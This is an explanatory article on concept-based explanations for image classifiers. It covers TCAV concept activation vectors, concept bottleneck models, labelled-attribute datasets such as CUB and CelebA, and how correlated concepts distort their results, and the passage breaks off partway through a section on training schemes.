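# Concept-based explanations and concept bottleneck models, tested on datasets with labelled attributes

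## Concepts, attribute labels and the datasets that carry them

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe what a neural network does in words people already use, such as "striped", "yellow belly" or "bone spur", instead of in pixels or the network's internal numbers. Some methods examine a network after training, while others build the named properties into the network from the start. To test either kind, researchers need data labelled with the properties of each example, and much of the evidence comes from a handful of such datasets, which cover birds, knees, traffic signs, faces and computer-drawn shapes. In all of them, properties tend to occur together. A bird with a yellow belly usually has a yellow breast as well, so it is hard to tell whether a network responds to the belly or the breast.

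### Networks, activations and concepts

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. It computes in layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The last layer's numbers are the class scores. Training runs examples with known classes through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to raise the score of the right class, so no one writes a rule for recognising a class such as "sparrow".

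A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. A layer of 512 units turns each photograph into 512 numbers, which one can picture as a point in 512-dimensional space. Later layers receive information about the photograph only through these numbers, but the units have no names, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading the list.

A linear classifier is the simplest tool for extracting information from activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes if the sum passes a threshold, so it divides the activation space with one flat boundary. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) describe how to apply one to a property such as stripes. Researchers run pictures with and without stripes through a trained network, record the activations of one layer, and fit a linear classifier to separate the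 two groups. If the classifier also works on new pictures, the activations differ systematically between striped and unstriped ones. This doesn't show that the network uses stripes for anything. Lee and colleagues report the caution that classifiers of this general type may find only a correlation between the activations and the property.

A concept is a property that people have a name for and that an example has, lacks, or has to some degree. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, sort concept-based methods by whether they introduce concepts after or during training. Post-hoc methods look for concepts in a trained network without changing it. Ante-hoc methods build concepts into the network during training. The best-known example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then uses those predictions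 to predict its answer.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argue that post-hoc methods depend on the network having learned the concept without being trained to, and fail when it has not. Training the network to predict the concepts removes that dependence but requires more labelling. A post-hoc method needs some examples with the concept and some without, whereas a concept bottleneck model needs an annotated concept dataset, in which every training example has a label for every concept as well as for the main task.

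### The main datasets

Concept labels can belong to single examples or to whole classes. For instance-level labels, someone judges each example separately, so two photographs of the same species may have different labels. Class-level labels are decided once per class and apply to all its members.

Concept researchers use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, more than any other dataset. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. The photographs came from Flickr, and the attribute vocabulary came from an online tool for identifying birds. The vocabulary has 28 groups, such as belly colour, and each possible value in a group is a yes-or-no attribute. There are 312 attributes in total, including 15 for belly colour. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks,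 labelled each photograph with these attributes.

The body parts in CUB were labelled more carefully than the attributes. Five workers marked the position of each part, and Wah and colleagues used the median, but each attribute label came from a single worker who, as Koh and colleagues note, was not a birding expert. Where one worker would call a belly red, another would call it rufous, a reddish brown. Workers also gave a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, a large image collection often used for pretraining, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

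The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that followed people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one of five visits. The task is to predict a severity grade, and the concepts are findings that radiologists graded on the same x-ray: bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space, each at particular places in the knee. Of 18 findings, they dropped the eight that were absent in at least 95% of the training data, leaving ten. Experts labelled each x-ray individually, which makes OAI a useful contrast to CUB. The care was uneven here too, because two readers judged the severity grade and the joint space, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, while only one reader judged everything else.

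Traffic signs take much less judgement to label. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 51,840 images of 43 types of sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, extracted them from about ten hours of video recorded on German roads. The images show a little over 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each. The benchmark has no concept labels, so Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, defined 43 concepts and assigned them to the sign types. The concepts are colours, shapes, numbers and symbols, and it is a coincidence that there are as many concepts as types. Class-level labels lose little here, because every stop sign, for example, is octagonal by regulation. The labels may still describe features that nobody could see in an image, because the smallest signs measure 15 by 15 pixels.

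The usual choice for faces is CelebA, MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each with its own (instance-level) labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Label quality varies widely between attributes. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), evaluators checked 50 positive and 50 negative images per attribute and found 85% of the labels correct overall. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people label the attributes independently. The two reached 95% consistency on only 12 of the 40, and agreed about as often as chance would predict on high cheekbones, pointed nose and oval face. It isn't clear that attributes like these have a correct label. Concept-model experiments tend to use only some of the 40 attributes in any case. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck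 Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, keeps the eight whose frequency in the images is closest to 50%.

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) is at the other extreme. It has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, but its attribute labels exist only as a table with one row per kind of animal. Each image gets its concept labels from the row for its kind of animal, as in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022), so a photograph that shows only a head still has a value for "has claws".

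Rendered scenes don't need human labellers. Heidemann and colleagues used the generator behind CLEVR, a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, to draw images with two to four objects each. A full dataset has 10,000 images. The concepts are six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Size, material and colour vary at random. The program that places the shapes also records them, so the labels are correct by definition, and the experimenter decides how often a cone appears together with a cube. But rendered scenes lack the mess of real photographs, and a result on six clean shapes may not carry over to 112 attributes of birds in foliage.

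### How a vote turned CUB's labels into class-level ones

Koh and colleagues thought the single-worker labels in CUB were too noisy to train on, so they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than 50% of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than ten species after the vote. That left 112 of the 312 attributes, and most later work on CUB has used the same 112.

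The vote relies on the assumption that birds of one species look alike and that the photographs show them alike. Koh and colleagues say this is mostly true, except when males differ from females, young birds differ from adults, or parts are hidden from the camera. If fewer than half of a species' photographs show a male, the vote can remove an attribute that only males have from the species' labels.

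In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the workers' labels for individual images match the species labels set by vote on about 82% of all pairs of image and concept. In about 64 to 65% of the mismatches, a worker marked a concept as present but the vote had set it to absent for that species. Saralajew and colleagues regard the mismatch as structural because agreement rises only to about 84% when they keep just the labels that workers were most certain of, which cover roughly 55% of the pairs.

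That argument seems a little hasty, because a worker can be certain that a rufous belly is red. A filter on certainty leaves this type of error in place, and in those cases the vote may well have improved the labels. Saralajew and colleagues themselves show a photograph of a bird's head for which the worker had filled in attributes of the body and tail. The 82% measures only how often the two sets of labels agree, so it doesn't show which set describes the birds more accurately. Anyone reporting concept accuracy on CUB still has to say which set they used, since a model that matched one set perfectly would score about 82% on the other.

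### Where correlation between concepts comes from

Heidemann and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the labels of every pair of concepts in CUB and in GTSRB. With present coded as 1 and absent as 0, a correlation of 1 means that two concepts always have the same label, 0 means that neither label helps to predict the other, and −1 means that they always have opposite labels. Among the most correlated pairs in CUB were a yellow breast with a yellow belly and a blue forehead with a blue crown. In GTSRB, the most correlated pair was the octagonal shape and the word "stop", because both appear only on stop signs. High correlations can arise in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

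Some correlations between concepts come from the objects themselves. Plumage colours run across neighbouring parts of a bird's body, and better labelling won't produce many birds with a yellow breast and a white belly if few exist. Engineers chose the stop sign's pairing, but it also exists on the road before anyone labels it. Other correlations look natural but come from the vocabulary. "Yellow underparts" and "yellow belly" are among CUB's most correlated pairs, and the belly is one of the underparts. A small bird can't also be medium-sized, so those two concepts have a strong negative correlation whatever birds are like.

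The second source is labelling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers marked a yellow breast in 70% of a species' photographs and a yellow belly in 60%, independently of each other. Then 46% of the photographs have one mark without the other. The majority vote gives every photograph both marks, which removes the cases that could have distinguished the two concepts. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the vote would label every photograph as having a yellow breast but no yellow belly. So the vote doesn't always raise a correlation, but it always removes the variation within a species. At most 200 different combinations of labels remain, one per species, however many photographs there are.

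Expert labels can also be wrong. In the OAI study, radiologists assessed bone spurs and bone hardening only in participants whose severity grade had reached 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, set these findings to zero for everyone else, so eight of the ten concepts are marked absent in all those knees. If some of those knees did have a small bone spur, this rule erased it and made the findings look more strongly correlated than they are.

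In rendered data, researchers build the correlation in. Heidemann and colleagues generated sets of scenes in which the correlation between torus and icosphere ranged from 0 to 1 while the other shapes stayed uncorrelated, and a further set without correlations for testing. Gupta and Narayanan describe a simpler dataset, BARS, in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green, so colour reveals orientation. A researcher can change the correlation and hold everything else fixed only with data of this kind. CUB's labels combine natural correlation with correlation introduced by labelling, and separating the two would take good labels for individual images.

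### Counting the discordant samples

A correlation between two concepts matters, whatever its source, because it removes examples in which exactly one of them is present. We call these examples discordant samples (Heidemann and colleagues call them independent samples). The correct labels for "yellow breast" and "yellow belly", for instance, differ only on discordant samples.

When each concept is present in half of the examples, their number follows directly from the correlation r. A yes-or-no variable that is 1 half of the time has variance 1/4. The covariance of two such variables is the share of examples with both present, minus 1/2 × 1/2. Dividing covariance by variance gives the correlation:

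r = (share with both − 1/4) / (1/4)

So the share with both present is (1 + r)/4. The breast is yellow in half of all examples, so the share with a yellow breast but no yellow belly is 1/2 − (1 + r)/4 = (1 − r)/4. The other two cells are calculated in the same way. The counts below are for 10,000 images and r = 0.9.

| | Yellow belly | No yellow belly |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | (1 + r)/4: 4,750 | (1 − r)/4: 250 |
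| No yellow breast | (1 − r)/4: 250 | (1 + r)/4: 4,750 |

The two concept labels differ in a fraction (1 − r)/2 of the images. In a dataset of 10,000 images, that is 5,000 images with no correlation, 500 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99. At r = 1 there are none, so no amount of such data could show which of the two concepts a model responds to.

Most real concepts are present in fewer than half of the examples. If each of the two concepts is present in a share p of the examples, the same steps give a discordant share of 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). In the CUB labels of Koh and colleagues, the ratio of positive to negative labels is about 1 to 9 on average. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the discordant share falls to 1.8%, or 180 images of 10,000, compared with 500 in the balanced case.

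Some datasets have far more usable concept pairs than others. Heidemann and colleagues split the test images for each pair into discordant ones and the rest, and required at least one positive and one negative example of each concept in both groups. In GTSRB, only 18 of the 903 possible pairs met this requirement. In CUB, they could plot 5,095 pairs, of which 119 had a correlation of 0.6 or more and 4,011 lay between −0.2 and 0.2. But with class-level labels, all the photographs of a CUB species are discordant for a given pair or none are. A discordant share of 1.8% would be about 210 photographs from only three or four species.

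## Reading concepts out of a trained network with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known post-hoc method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It needs only a few dozen example images per concept, so it is easy to try on almost any image classifier. However, the "concept" becomes whatever the example images have in common, so if two concepts usually occur together, it may include both.

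### From example images to a TCAV score

Suppose a network recognises zebras and a user wants to know whether stripes affect its predictions. The user collects images of striped things and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected only 30 pictures per concept with an image search engine.

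The user then fits a linear classifier that separates the striped images from the random ones by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights form a vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This vector is the concept activation vector (CAV).

The next step uses photographs of zebras. For each photograph x, the user calculates how fast the zebra score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV. This is a directional derivative:

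S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the layer's activations, v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. The gradient ∇h gives the slope of that score with respect to each activation. If S(x) is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. A score of 1 means that a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for every photograph, and 0 means that it never does. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), so tiny and huge effects count equally. Kim and colleagues mention that the size could be used as well.

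Even two random sets of images produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many different random sets, typically 500, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They discard concepts that fail. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the test removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras. But the test only measures whether the score is stable when the random images change. If the concept images share a second property, it will affect every run in the same way, so the test won't detect it.

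### What the method claims, and the caption test

Kim and colleagues claim that the TCAV score measures how important a user-chosen concept is to a class as a whole, without retraining the network. On GoogLeNet and the later Inception V3, red scored high for fire engines and stripes for zebras. "Female" scored high for aprons, which they interpret as a bias in the network. They also studied a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, aneurysms that are diagnostic of a higher grade scored fairly high, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2.

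To check that a CAV represents its concept, the TCAV paper ranks other pictures by how well their activations align with it. A vector learned from pictures of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest among a set of striped images. The paper counts this as confirmation, which it partly is, but it also means that the "CEO" vector responds to suits, so a TCAV score for "CEO" could reflect only suits.

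Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Kim and colleagues wrote a word into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on different versions of the data. In one version the word always named the class, and in the others a random word replaced it in a different share of the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy should be high if the network had relied on the picture and low if it had relied on the caption.

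For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and the picture's TCAV score grew with the caption noise. For comparison, 50 people used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a class score, to judge which of the two concepts was more important. They were right only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

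This is a good result, because with no noise the caption and the class agree in every training image. But the experimenters made the CAVs for captions from images in which they had kept the caption intact and shuffled all other pixels, so the captions appeared without a recognisable cab or cucumber. Similar samples are much harder to find for bird attributes, such as photographs of birds with a yellow breast and no yellow belly.

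### A worked example with two correlated concepts

Suppose a layer encodes the two concepts as cleanly as possible. For each image, let c1 be 1 if the breast is yellow and 0 if not, and let c2 be the same for the belly. The activations are

a = c1·u1 + c2·u2 + noise

where u1 and u2 are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the noise is random, with an average of zero and the same variance in every direction. This representation is disentangled, so any mixing must come from the way we look for the concepts. Each concept is present in half of the images, and their correlation is r = 0.8. Then 90% of the images with a yellow breast also have a yellow belly, compared with 10% of the images without a yellow breast.

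The simplest concept vector is the difference of means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. For the breast:

- average with a yellow breast: u1 + 0.9·u2
- average without: 0.1·u2
- difference: v1 = u1 + 0.8·u2

The coefficient 0.8 is the correlation. Using random images instead of images without the concept gives a shorter vector in the same direction. Lee and colleagues also describe a variant that averages only the concept images. Here it would give u1 + 0.9·u2, which includes slightly more of u2.

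By symmetry, the vector for the belly is v2 = 0.8·u1 + u2. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is

(0.8 + 0.8) / (1 + 0.64) = 0.98

which means that they are about 13 degrees apart, although the network keeps the concepts at 90 degrees.

If a class's score depends only on the belly, so that its gradient is u2, the derivative along v1 (scaled to length 1) is 0.62 for every image. The TCAV score for "yellow breast" is therefore 1, although the class score does not depend on the breast. Repeating the procedure with fresh random images won't reveal the error, because every run reproduces the same mixture.

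### How far a trained classifier repairs the error

Kim and colleagues fit a classifier instead of subtracting means, and this helps a lot. The linear classifier that predicts c1 with the smallest squared error looks for the combination of activations that best separates the two groups. If σ² is the noise variance, the ratio of its weights is

weight on u2 / weight on u1 = 4rσ² / (1 + 4σ² − r²)

At r = 0.8 and σ² = 0.01, this is 0.032/0.40, or 8%.

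| Noise variance | Weight on u2 relative to u1 | Cosine between the two concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.95 |
| Difference of means, any noise | 80% | 0.98 |

The classifier can predict the breast attribute directly from u1 when there is little noise. As noise increases, u1 becomes less reliable, and the belly provides useful extra evidence because the two attributes usually agree. The mixed vector therefore gives better predictions on data with this correlation.

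The classifier can learn to ignore the belly only from discordant images, where c1 and c2 differ. In all other images c1 equals c2, so apart from noise the activations are either zero or u1 + u2, and any split of the weight between u1 and u2 with the same total fits them equally well. Here 10% of the images are discordant, so among 30 images of yellow breasts, about three would lack a yellow belly, and a classifier with hundreds of weights has to learn the difference from those three. Users with few images often penalise large weights to avoid overfitting, and a squared penalty has the same effect in the formula as extra noise. If r = 1, the ratio is 1 at any noise level.

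Even in the good case, the TCAV score for "yellow breast" is still 1. A leftover weight of 8% is positive, so the derivative for the class that depends only on the belly drops from 0.62 to 0.08 but stays above zero for every image. Because the score depends only on the derivative's sign, it doesn't reflect the classifier's improvement.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) concludes that CAVs cannot separate a concept's contribution from that of correlated concepts, because they analyse one concept at a time. This seems too strong for the vector, since a classifier for a single concept came close to separating them in the example. The conclusion seems right for the TCAV score, and *ICON decomposition* correctly warns that a concept the model never used can look important because it is correlated with one the model did use.

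Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, prefer a vector in the direction of the difference of means, because a classifier's weights also pick up noise and unrelated features. But this vector mixes correlated concepts the most. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the example images from one class when looking for an unwanted feature, so that the concepts that define the class vary less. This won't work with class-level labels on CUB, because they don't vary within a species.

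### Entangled vectors in drawn shapes

The worked example assumes a clean representation. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in real networks. They built Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn images that each contain several shapes with a colour, a texture and other properties, and trained a separate network on each of three versions. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together.

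The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had CAVs with a negative cosine, so a vector labelled "red" also means "not blue" and "not green".

Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that the network probably doesn't use red, which would make the high score for "red" an error of the method.

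I'm not sure that follows.

A network that required red would miss the striped triangles of other colours, so perfect accuracy rules that out. But every red shape in this version is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making an error. Red striped squares, which the network never saw in training, would be a better test.

The choice of layer can also change the result. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence when measured at one layer and a negative one at the next, although linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Layers were evenly divided between positive and negative influence for only 5.5% of the scores on Elements and 2.1% of those on ImageNet.

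### The choice of example images and concepts

In the worked example, the correlation in the example images determines how much the vectors mix, so a different collection of images should give a different vector for the same concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each of two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Each vector detected its concept well within its own collection, but the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was about 0.08, which means they were almost perpendicular on average.

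Some of that gap may come from noise in the classifier weights, since two quite different weight vectors can detect a concept equally well. The noise is still a problem for TCAV, which uses the direction of the vector itself. A simpler method, which explains the network's predictions directly from the concept labels, was just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. It explained hockey arenas with grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards when the labels came from ADE20k, and with playthings and roads when they came from Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using example images that resemble the network's training data.

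The random images also affect the vector. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. With random images as the contrast, the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate. With images in which experts had marked the feature as absent, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but the vectors for opposite features, such as regular and irregular vessels, were often the most similar pairs. They suspect this happened because both vectors had the same contrast images. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts, although many of the TCAV scores were stable across layers and agreed with medical expectations, so a user who saw only the scores would probably have trusted them.

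Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain. They therefore doubt that a network detects a bathtub before it recognises a bathroom, as explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" suggests. They measured how well a model ranks images with a concept or class above those without it, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for concepts in Broden, a large collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. All five of the main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

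The comparison somewhat favours the scene classes, because their figures come from a network trained on those classes, while the concepts were predicted by only a linear model on top of a network trained on ImageNet. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a scene network and found no significant difference. A gap this large is hard to explain by the set-up alone, though a network could still use weak evidence of a bathtub even if it can't detect bathtubs reliably.

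The same paper reports a study in which 125 people marked which concepts were present in an image and guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. With 8 concepts on the list, people found 71.7% of those present, and with 32 they found 56.8%. The median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. People guessed the network's prediction correctly about 64% of the time whatever the number of concepts, compared with 60% for those who saw only example images for each class. When asked about explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32.

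Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts per explanation from this. The limit reflects what people prefer more than what they can do, because the recognition task stopped at 32 concepts and performance had already been falling as the number rose above 8. TCAV users can easily stay below the limit because they pick the concepts, but an explanation that lists all 112 CUB attributes far exceeds it.

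### Changing the concept instead of looking for it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, avoid concept vectors altogether. Suppose that cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. To find out whether a bicycle classifier relies on cars, one could edit the cars out of the pictures and see whether the bicycle score changes. The causal concept effect is the average change:

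CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the network's output for image I, and E is the average over images. do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image and leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from selecting images that already contain a car, because those images would usually contain a bicycle too.

Goyal and colleagues first tried this on BARS, with orientation as the class and colour as the concept. They could redraw each bar in the other colour, so they knew colour's true effect. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The trained network still learned to ignore colour, and the true effect was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, which is the same error as in the worked example.

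They repeated the comparison with an object pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and with blond hair in CelebA, where the task was to classify faces as male or female. The bias column gives the share of each class that has the concept.

| Data | Bias | True effect | Estimated effect | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
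| Bars, colour | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blond hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces, blond hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The TCAV scores in the last column are shares of images, with a neutral value of 0.5, so 0.76 next to a true effect of 0.00 is a smaller error than it looks. A score of 1.00 is also consistent with a true effect of 0.58, because TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect. The serious errors are the cases where the network didn't use colour but TCAV still indicated an influence.

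For faces, the "true" effect is an approximation, because nobody can change only a photographed person's hair. Goyal and colleagues approximated it with StarGAN, a network that edits faces. They estimated the effects with another image generator, a conditional variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data. It generates pairs of images meant to differ only in the concept, and the estimate is the average difference in the classifier's output. A second version, which redraws real images with the concept flipped, did much worse on the bars. It gave 0.30 where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.04 where it was 0.39.

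The generator can also learn the correlation. Goyal and colleagues warn that it might draw cars whenever it draws bicycles. To draw a bird with a yellow breast and a white belly, it would have to learn from discordant samples, so the shortage of these samples limits the generator too. The definition also assumes that one can change a concept without changing the others, which is false for mutually exclusive concepts such as "small" and "medium-sized".

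### Separating the vectors after training

Erogullari and colleagues keep the vectors and try to pull them apart, without retraining the network. (Other methods decorrelate the activations during training.) They fit the vectors for all concepts together and minimise

L = L_CAV + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term keeps each vector close to the direction estimated from the data. C is a matrix with one concept vector per row, so when the vectors have length 1, CCᵀ contains the cosine between every pair. I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, where each vector is paired with itself, and 0s elsewhere. The second term therefore penalises every pair of different vectors that isn't perpendicular, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Another weight, β, can increase the penalty for chosen pairs.

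They tested this with two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds. In FunnyBirds they gave 70% of the birds with a given beak the same type of tail. After 300 rounds of optimisation, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so in every experiment. They measured how well the vectors still detected their concepts using the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The average AUROC fell only slightly. It rose for some concepts and fell for others, with the largest gain for "pale skin" and the largest loss for "young". In a separate run on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave good results on both measures, and much larger values ruined detection.

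A high AUROC doesn't show that a vector is pure, because a mixed vector also detects its concept well when the test images have the same correlation. The steering experiments are more informative. Erogullari and colleagues added the "necktie" vector to the internal code of an image generator. The original vector added a necktie, a moustache and eyeglasses, while the adjusted vector added the necktie with much less of the other two features. This evidence comes from a few example pictures rather than a measurement. For language models, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering one concept also moved others, even when the concepts were only weakly correlated in the data.

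In another experiment, a date was stamped on 40% of the CelebA images with blond hair and on 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn the stamp as a shortcut. A white box was also added to half of the stamped images and to 10% of the rest. Using the original vector to remove the stamp's direction from the activations improved accuracy on stamped images a little, but sharply reduced accuracy on clean images because the removal damaged other concepts. With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both.

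The worked example suggests why this can succeed. There, the perpendicular pair closest to v1 and v2 is u1 and u2, so the penalty would recover the true directions. This recovery depends on the 13-degree angle between v1 and v2, which the discordant samples create. If r = 1, the two vectors coincide, and nothing determines which way each should turn.

It also depends on u1 and u2 being perpendicular in the network. If they were 60 degrees apart, the penalty would, by symmetry, turn each vector 15 degrees too far, and the breast vector would then point slightly away from anything that depends only on the belly. The TCAV score for "yellow breast" in that class would flip from 1 to 0, and both values would be wrong. Kim and colleagues consider it natural for the vectors of related concepts, such as brown and black hair, to be far from perpendicular. CelebA's 40 attributes include both "goatee"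 and "no beard", and it's hard to see why their vectors should be perpendicular.

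## Concept bottleneck models and the correction of concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has one unit for each named concept and computes its answer only from those units, so a user knows where each concept is and can change its value. With TCAV, the user has to look for a concept in a network not trained to represent it, and may find a mixture of two concepts.

The idea behind CBMs predates the name. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues, working on faces, and Lampert and colleagues, working on animals, built classifiers that first predicted attributes and then used them to reach an answer. Koh and colleagues recount that neural networks trained directly on the final task soon became more accurate than these systems. Attribute-based classifiers remained popular mainly where training examples were scarce, because a rarely photographed animal may share its attributes with common ones. In 2020,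 Koh and colleagues revived the approach with a simple method for turning almost any neural network into a CBM.

### One bird through the model

A CBM computes its answer in two steps:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The concept encoder g turns the image x into k numbers, one per concept. The label predictor f computes the answer ŷ from those numbers alone. To build such a model from an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to k units and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label. Their bird model has 112 concept units and a single linear layer as its label predictor, while their knee model has ten concept units and uses a small non-linear network. Both models need concept labels only during training.

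Suppose a much smaller model distinguishes two birds, the Savannah sparrow and Le Conte's sparrow, by three concepts. With invented weights, its label predictor computes

score = 3·(striped chest) + 1·(white throat) − 3·(warm-coloured eyebrow) − 1

and converts the score into a probability of "Savannah sparrow" with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but the encoder has missed the stripes on its chest.

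| | Striped chest | White throat | Warm-coloured eyebrow | Score | Probability of Savannah sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 31% |
| After one correction | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 87% |

The model first predicts "Le Conte's sparrow". A user who sees the stripes changes that concept's value from 0.1 to 1, the label predictor recomputes the score, and the prediction changes to "Savannah sparrow". This correction, called an intervention, also explains the error to the user by showing that missing the stripes was enough to cause it.

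An intervention changes a concept's predicted value in the model without changing anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis, but correcting a wrong prediction of swelling can improve the model's diagnosis.

Correcting one concept also leaves the others unchanged. If the encoder has missed both a yellow breast and a yellow belly, correcting the breast leaves the belly wrong, even if the two usually go together in real birds. On CUB, Koh and colleagues correct a whole group of attributes at once, so one answer about wing colour sets every wing-colour unit, but breast colour and belly colour are separate groups.

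### Three ways to train the two parts

Let cᵢⱼ be the label of concept j for example i, and yᵢ the correct answer. The loss L_C measures how far a predicted concept is from its label, and L_Y measures how far the predicted answer is from the correct one. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

In independent training, each part learns from the labels alone:

- g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)
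- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The label predictor therefore learns from true concept values, although it will receive predicted ones in use. Sequential training removes this mismatch. It trains g in the same way, freezes it, and then trains f on the encoder's predictions:

- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

If the encoder often misses striped chests, a sequentially trained label predictor can learn to rely less on them. Joint training adjusts both parts together:

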